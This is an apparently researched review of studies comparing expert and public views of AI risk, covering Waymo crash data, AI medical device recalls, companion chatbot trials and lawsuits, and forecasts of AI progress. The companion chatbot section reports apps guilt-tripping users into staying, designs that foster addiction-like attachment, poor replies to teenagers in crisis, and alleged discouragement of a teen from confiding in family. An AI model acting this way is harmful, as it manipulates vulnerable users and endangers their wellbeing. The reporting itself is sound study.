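If the public's fears came mostly from unfamiliarity, people who work on AI should be less afraid. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared about 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), which appeared in a journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each one was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

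| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Good overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, but they still did not rate the scenarios as good on average. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk in predicting whether an expert would call AI's effects good, compared with about twice as much as perceived risk for the public.

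Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was weaker among experts, at −0.30. One possible explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people's general feeling about AI shapes both opinions. Experts may know enough about particular systems to judge risk and benefit more independently. Because a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, a strong negative correlation is some evidence that people are judging by feeling.

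On average, the public and the experts broadly agreed about which scenarios were more likely, but some differences were large. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. The experts thought AI was more likely to improve health, but they also thought at least one harm was more likely, that AI would favour certain groups of people.

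The experts' lower risk ratings can't be assumed correct. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing published authors, and more than half of those recruited described their knowledge as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. About 78% were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51. Men and younger people tend to be less wary of new technology, which could account for some of the gap in ratings. People who think AI is dangerous may also be less likely to choose a career developing it.

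Another survey found large gaps between experts and the public in some areas and none in others. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect Americans over the next 20 years. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

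| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's overall effect and about problem-solving, but just as pessimistic about relationships. Uses of AI in love and friendship are also among those that people find most unnatural. If the public's pessimism about relationships came only from ignorance of AI, experts should have shared less of it. But experts may share the public's distaste for artificial companions, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that the fear is justified. The superforecasters were less worried, perhaps because they thought harder about the evidence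 or because they are a different kind of person. Measured effects on people who use AI companions are better evidence than any of these opinions.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's undated *comparing general public views with expert opinions* also found that the public and experts agreed about relationships, which 46% of each group expected AI to harm more than help. Experts were often more worried about other areas. For example, 70% of experts expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on wealth inequality, compared with 37% of the public, and 79% expected a mostly negative effect on privacy, compared with 66%. The public was more worried about jobs, by 55% to 43%.

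### Present harms and extinction

The novelty heuristic predicts that people will worry most about AI's least familiar dangers. Biased decisions, false news and lost jobs are old problems that AI could make worse, whereas human extinction caused by a machine would be entirely new and would also score extremely high on dread.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers. They were much more worried about present harms than about extinction. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

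These results count against a simple version of the prediction, in which newness alone makes a danger more frightening, but they don't show that newness has no effect. People's worry also depends on how likely and how bad they think a danger is, and many people probably find extinction far-fetched. A fair test would compare an old danger and a new one that people thought were equally likely and equally serious. Some people may also avoid thinking about extinction at all. One person interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* found words like "catastrophic" too alarming and said, "I switch off completely".

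People who worry more about present harms can also take extinction seriously. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing with such a statement takes little conviction, but the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do not show that the public dismisses the danger.

Familiarity with the arguments about extinction may affect people's estimates of the risk less than one would expect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Beforehand, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew a lot. The median answer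 was between 40% and 60%.

The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Afterwards, people who had known less gave higher estimates on average. A survey taken only then would have seemed to show that unfamiliarity caused the fear, when the newcomers had just heard arguments that the others already knew.

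The audience was far from typical, since people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The study also measured familiarity with arguments about AI rather than experience of using it.

### Experience and acceptance

People who have used AI are more accepting of it. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between people's general experience with AI and how acceptable they found its uses. The typical correlation between experience with a particular use and acceptance of it was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. People with experience of a use also saw it as more beneficial, less risky, less dishonest and less unnatural. The uses people had most experience with, such as help with office tasks, tended to be the most accepted.

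Eriksson and colleagues suggest that experience changes attitudes: people who use an AI system come to see it as less risky or less unnatural, and then accept it more. They calculate that the five qualities account for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. But they measured everything in one survey, so the causes could run the other way, since someone who thinks AI is useful and harmless is more likely to try it. Age or an interest in gadgets could also lead people both to use AI and to approve of it.

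Organisations' uses of AI offer a partial test, because people often don't choose them. A customer may have to talk to a company's chatbot, and an employee may have to accept a work schedule that AI drew up. If the link came entirely from people seeking out what they already liked, it should mostly disappear for these uses. It is weaker than for personal uses but still present, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. However, people have some choice about which companies they deal with, and those who like AI may be more likely to notice and report having used it.

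In the study of moral opposition, people's attitudes predicted how much they used AI up to 573 days later, as one would expect if attitudes affect use. This isn't proof, because people who scored high on moral opposition may already have been avoiding AI before the first survey and continued to do so. An experiment that gave a random half of a group free access to an AI system, then compared the two halves' opinions a few months later, would separate the explanations much better.

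Familiarity with AI does not always seem to reassure people. The Pew Research Center found that in 2021, before most Americans had used a chatbot, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. By 2025, when chatbots were common, the figure was 50%. AI had also become much more capable in the meantime, and news coverage had grown, which may have given some people more to worry about. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can be more concerned about particular risks.

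Even if using AI makes people less afraid, their new opinion may be no more accurate than the old one. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people can come to like things merely by seeing them often. Experience teaches users about frequent, obvious faults, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but much less about rare or slow harms. By the rule of three, a person who has taken 300 driverless taxi rides without injury can rule out only a risk above about 1 in 100 per ride, which is far higher than passengers would accept. To learn whether the taxis are safer than human drivers, the passenger would need crash records covering millions of miles.

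## Safety records of AI systems in use

One driverless taxi company, Waymo, now has crash records covering hundreds of millions of miles. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities, yet most people say they would not feel comfortable in a driverless car. The evidence on AI medical devices and companion chatbots is weaker, because device recalls are only an indirect sign of harm and the main chatbot trials have lasted a month or less.

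### Self-driving cars

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable" (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 40% of the few who had taken a ride, though people who already trusted the cars were probably more likely to try one.

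Living near driverless cars does not seem to remove people's doubts about them. Waymo had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2026, but most residents of Los Angeles County were sceptical that spring about the safety of driverless car services, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy.

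It is less clear whether the fear is fading. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that the share of American drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% in a year, while six in ten were still afraid. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026), published in October, says that Americans may be warming to the cars. But *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated taxis fell from 2019 to 2025, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. Artificiality can't explain the difference, since a driverless train is as artificial as a driverless taxi. The explanation might be familiarity, since driverless trains have carried passengers since the 1980s, or the fact that trains run on tracks and rarely encounter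 cyclists.

The most useful independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation. Federal rules made companies report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the two kinds of report comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, first read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

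Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that mode, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo did not then use. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

Waymo also publishes its own analysis, which covers many more miles:

| Crashes in which someone was injured | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
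|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million (2021–2024) | 271.3 million (to June 2026) |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' rate per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |
| Range allowing for chance | 68% to 89% | about 79% to 85% |

The rates differ because the two analyses count differently. Waymo includes any alleged injury, raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues left out many minor complaints and made neither adjustment. The two reductions are still nearly the same, so the result doesn't depend much on these choices. But both analyses rely on Waymo's honesty, since they use the company's mileage figures and its crash reports to the government.

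Results for single cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where their data on human drivers included Oakland and other surrounding areas that Waymo did not serve. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

Some of the advantage in injuries comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes at all companies with human ones and found that 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't explain the 68% reduction, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt. They also don't explain the 82% reduction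 Waymo reports in crashes where any vehicle's airbag deployed, since a Waymo's airbags go off even when it is empty.

The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but a sober, careful driver has less to gain from taking one than the average suggests.

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to estimate how their rate of serious crashes compares with that of human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

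Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare separately. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in one about every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about 6 over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in only 2, chance could explain the difference. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and none of its main cities gets much snow.

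The cars also share their software, so many of them can fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymos stopped in the road across the city. A fault that made many cars do something more dangerous at once could worsen their safety record in a day.

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, and most of those companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate their own crash rates. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a record too short to show much about safety. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, an average driver would have a 21% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. By the rule of three, Tesla's true rate could be nearly twice the human one.

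In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a self-driving system that is free to download, in simulation and on a track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Nobody runs a taxi service with it in that state, so it isn't typical of Waymo's competitors. But it is as new and artificial as Waymo's system, so anyone judging by those two features would rate them equally dangerous.

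There is some evidence that other companies' self-driving cars share one of Waymo's strengths. Human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind. In Jang's data, self-driving cars hit the car in front only about 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind. Without the largest company, the figure was 0.14, but so few crashes remained that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45. The ratio also doesn't measure how often crashes occur.

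For Waymo on city streets, the public's fear of crashes is unfounded. On the rates in the table, riding 1,000 miles in an average driver's car instead of a Waymo adds between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points to the chance of being in a crash that injures someone. Whether the fear is justified for other companies, or for freeways and snow, is undecided. Safe systems differ from dangerous ones in their crash rate per mile under the conditions in which people will use them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale" and warning that federal data collection is too poor to monitor a large expansion.

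### AI medical devices

In a December 2022 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. The AI devices already in American hospitals are mostly software that helps doctors read scans. Nearly all reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows the FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route usually requires no new trial on patients. In effect, the FDA treats resemblance to an older product as evidence of safety.

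Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), searched FDA recall records up to November 2024 for the 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or failures in the devices' operation caused 44.

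They also report that 79 of the recalls, or 43.4%, came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). This comparison may overstate how early AI devices fail, because they are newer on average than other devices, and a device that the FDA cleared ten months ago can't have had a recall in its third year. Suppose every device has the same small risk of recall each year. Among 100 devices followed for five years, about 20% of recalls would come in the first year. Adding 100 devices cleared only a year ago would raise that share to a third, although no device has become riskier. The 43.4% is also a share of recalls rather than devices, and the recalled devices had three recalls each on average.

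Recall-free survival avoids both problems. At each point after clearance, it compares the number of devices recalled for the first time with the number still under observation, so a recent device counts only for the time it has been on sale. Lee and colleagues report that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Of the devices with no recall after one year, 96.8% (93.5/96.6) therefore still had none after three. The square root of 96.8% is 98.4%, so the average yearly risk of a first recall over those two years was 1.6%.

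| Time since clearance | Share still without a recall at the end | Average yearly risk of a first recall |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The risk of recall in the first year is nearly four times as high as in the fourth and fifth, a steeper fall than for new drugs. This supports the novelty heuristic, with a few reservations. The figures for later years come only from devices that the FDA cleared some time ago, which may have been simpler products. The risk may also fall without any device improving, because faulty devices drop out early, as the flimsy machines did in Ord's example. Even in the first year, about 29 devices in 30 had no recall.

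A device can be recalled without having injured anyone, and some recalls had nothing to do with AI. One was for a probe whose handle might crack, and another was for grease that caused marks on head scans. By November 2024, the FDA had received 489 reports of adverse events for the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These reports miss many harms, especially when a doctor never learns that the software overlooked a tumour.

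Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (testing on data from real patients), and 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6) for devices from publicly traded companies. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. A simpler possibility is that publicly traded companies sell far more units, so more people can notice a fault.

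The result for validation is harder to explain by exposure alone, because the analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. It still doesn't prove that validation prevents faults, since careful companies may both test their devices and build them well. Whatever the reason for the link, a hospital can use validation to choose between two AI devices, but it can't use naturalness because both are equally artificial.

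So the warning about newness was partly right, because new devices do need closer watching in their first year. Whether AI makes a device more dangerous is still unknown. Answering that would require recall figures for similar devices without AI, followed for equally long and used on as many patients.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, play the part of a friend or partner, and some people use general assistants like ChatGPT in the same way. Few uses of AI strike people as more unnatural. The usual fear is that these chatbots make lonely people lonelier by replacing human company.

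Companion chatbots seem to reduce loneliness in the short term. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that a 15-minute conversation with one made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, people felt some relief each day.

Longer trials have found little lasting benefit. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) assigned about 300 new university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, message a supportive chatbot or write a short daily journal entry. After two weeks, the students who had texted a person were less lonely, while the chatbot worked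 no better than the journal. Neither trial provides much evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

Heavy chatbot users do worse, but the reason is unclear. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of voice and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how these people would have changed without one.

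The best evidence on dependence comes from an experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute. They adjusted the inner workings of a language model to vary how strongly it behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to different versions. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists associate this pattern, wanting something more while liking it less, with addiction. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to people's mental or social health.

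Every version in that experiment was equally artificial, so artificiality can't have caused the difference between them. Attachment also didn't simply increase as the chatbot seemed more human, because a moderately relationship-seeking version produced more of it than an extreme one. The difference came from how strongly the chatbot was designed to seek a relationship, which companies can change. Some companies choose instead to encourage engagement. In another 2025 study, De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep them talking, for example by making them feel guilty, and experiments showed that such tactics worked.

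The most serious worry is how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) posed as teenagers in conversations with 25 chatbots and described suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or drug use. General assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time and companion chatbots 22%. The study measured the chatbots' replies, not their effects on users, and companies have since updated many of these products. Still, a reply that ignores a suicidal teenager could plausibly cause harm, and anyone can test for such replies before a product goes on sale.

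Several families say that such harm has already happened. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense and sexualised relationship. Character.AI contested the claims and argued that free speech protected its chatbots' output, but in May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead. The company stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s that November. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, which left unresolved what had caused the deaths.

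The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he violated its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. This does not fully answer the allegation, because a chatbot could give good advice 100 times and still do damage in other messages. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

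These cases can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death, but not whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of those 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and many would have used it shortly before. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, far too few to detect in national statistics. ChatGPT might also prevent some deaths by persuading people to call a helpline.

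It is therefore still unclear whether the alarm about companion chatbots is justified. In experiments, chatbots briefly relieved loneliness, and people grew more attached to relationship-seeking chatbots. Heavy use is correlated with loneliness, but this does not show that it causes loneliness. The claims about deaths are allegations, though they are serious enough to justify precautions for teenagers now. To choose those precautions, it helps to know how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis, whether its safeguards hold up over a long conversation, and whether it tries to stop people from leaving. How unnatural the chatbot seems is of little help in that choice.

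## How well "little will change" has predicted AI progress

Predicting that little will change works well on many questions, but it has worked badly on what AI can do. This matters for judging risk because the safety record of today's AI systems is a better guide to the safety of next year's systems if they are similar to today's.

We can check the no-change forecast against outcomes because it is a belief about what will happen, whereas status quo bias is a preference.

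### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that encouraged participants to forecast accurately and give reasons that would improve others' forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

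The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with two simple rules. One predicts that a quantity will stay at its present level, and the other extends its recent trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, although superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

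The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Zucker's *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* describes an earlier study with similar findings, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,000 predictions from 284 political experts over several decades. The experts barely did better than chance, and did worse than simple models that extended recent trends.

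The tournament's AI questions went differently. Three asked how well language models would score on standard tests, and a fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
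| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The no-change rule must have done even worse on these questions. A record score can't fall, so anyone who expected some progress was closer to the truth than someone who expected none.

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance isn't proved wrong when it occurs, but all four surprises were in the same direction. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The results were not independent, since general advances in language models contributed to all of them, so the table is closer to evidence of one large mistake, underestimating those advances, than of four separate ones.

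The participants overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did. The median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) in 2024. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, about the same as in 2022, so the no-change rule was almost exactly right.

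One likely reason for the contrast is that a carbon capture plant needs a site, permits, investors and years of construction, while an AI company can train a better model within months. If so, a forecaster should expect more continuity where progress depends on large construction projects, including in the parts of the AI industry that need new power stations.

### Why the no-change rule did well overall

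The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts little change will do well on such questions, even if it misses every important change.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecasting tournament asks about 40 possible changes, and only 4 happen.

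| Forecaster | Chance given to the 36 changes that didn't happen | Chance given to the 4 that did | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects little change | 5% | 5% | 0.093 |
| Always allows for change | 25% | 25% | 0.113 |
| Can partly tell the cases apart | 10% | 50% | 0.034 |

The first forecaster beats the second, although the second gave five times as much probability to each change that happened. The third does much better than either because this forecaster has some idea of which things are about to change. The no-change rule's good average in the real tournament therefore shows that most questions were about stable things and that participants couldn't pick out the exceptions well enough. That average doesn't justify applying the rule to AI, which had been changing quickly for years.

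The average also weights every question equally, so the forecaster with the best score may still have missed the most important change.

Simple hit rates are also unfair to people who make bold predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, says that predicting nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". It has graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024 and counts 31 as correct, 8 as partly correct and 20 as wrong. Of its ten predictions from 2025, only two were fully correct. Someone who had bet against all of them might have had a similar or better record, but would have told readers very little.

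### The same level or the same trend

"Things will go on as before" can mean that a quantity will stay the same, or that it will keep changing in the same way. For something that grows quickly, these are very different forecasts. Suppose a quantity has doubled in the past year, from 5 to 10:

| What stays the same | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 10 | 10 | 10 |
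| The yearly gain (5 a year) | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| The growth rate (doubling each year) | 20 | 80 | 320 |

If the doubling continues, after five years the no-change forecast is too low by a factor of 32, and the forecast of steady yearly gains is too low by a factor of nine. Over one month, however, the quantity grows only from 10 to about 10.6, so someone who makes a new no-change forecast every month will keep finding that it was nearly right.

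In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland predicted the growth of driverless taxis by assuming that their share of American ride-hailing trips would double every year. Starting from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024, the share would reach 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected faster growth, to 7.3% by 2027. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and manufacturing, and compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

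A growth trend can't continue forever either. If the share of trips kept doubling after 2030, it would pass 100% in 2033. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Test scores follow a similar curve, because they can't exceed 100%. Extending the growth rate is a better starting point than assuming the level will stay the same, but forecasters still have to ask what might stop the growth and when.

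### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results. The forecasters were unlikely to assume that little would change, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

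| | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
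| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were very close on two of the five tests, reasonably close on two more, and much too low on the fifth, which covered computer security. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on that test for fear of drawing attention to how hackers could use their models.

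Six of the seven median forecasts were closer to the result than a no-change forecast would have been, though the margin was narrow for software repairs. The exception was public concern, which hardly rose. Respondents who expected it to jump mentioned job losses and growing worry about AI safety. Epoch AI compares this error to technologists' familiar habit of overestimating how important their technology is to everyone else.

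The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion total used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the three companies' total was already about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so even respondents who extended a fast trend underestimated it.

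Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters predicted test results more accurately because there was more good data to extrapolate. That seems plausible, but seven questions in one year are too few to establish it. The survey shows that expecting rapid progress doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. People who thought machines would outperform all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who thought it would take longer.

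### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group about once a month. It includes 339 experts, among them leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

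Some of their forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the article points out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. That is a fair reason not to read too much into the jump, but the experts had still expected it to take five years for any model to score that high.

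A second example is the length of tasks AI can do. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks and recording how long each would take a human expert. The panel's survey of April and May 2026 defined this horizon as the longest task a model could complete with 80% success. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

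On 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the experts', with more than seven months to go. The median expert thought there was an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubled only once a year from then, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

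The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. It is sensible to revise a forecast after new evidence, but forecasters who can predict that they will revise upwards next year should raise their forecasts now. One round of upward revisions doesn't show that the experts are failing to do this, though several rounds would suggest it.

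These early results also exaggerate how often the panel is too cautious. If experts predict that something will take until 2030, fast progress can prove them wrong in 2026, but slow progress can't until 2030. Most of the forecasts that have failed by now will therefore be ones that underestimated progress. The 2025 survey is fairer in this respect, because its questions all had the same deadline and Epoch AI graded both overestimates and underestimates.

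### The Millennium Prize Problems

The panel's most striking underestimate concerned mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked the panel's experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. Their median answers were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the panel's own report, *Wave 2* (2025).

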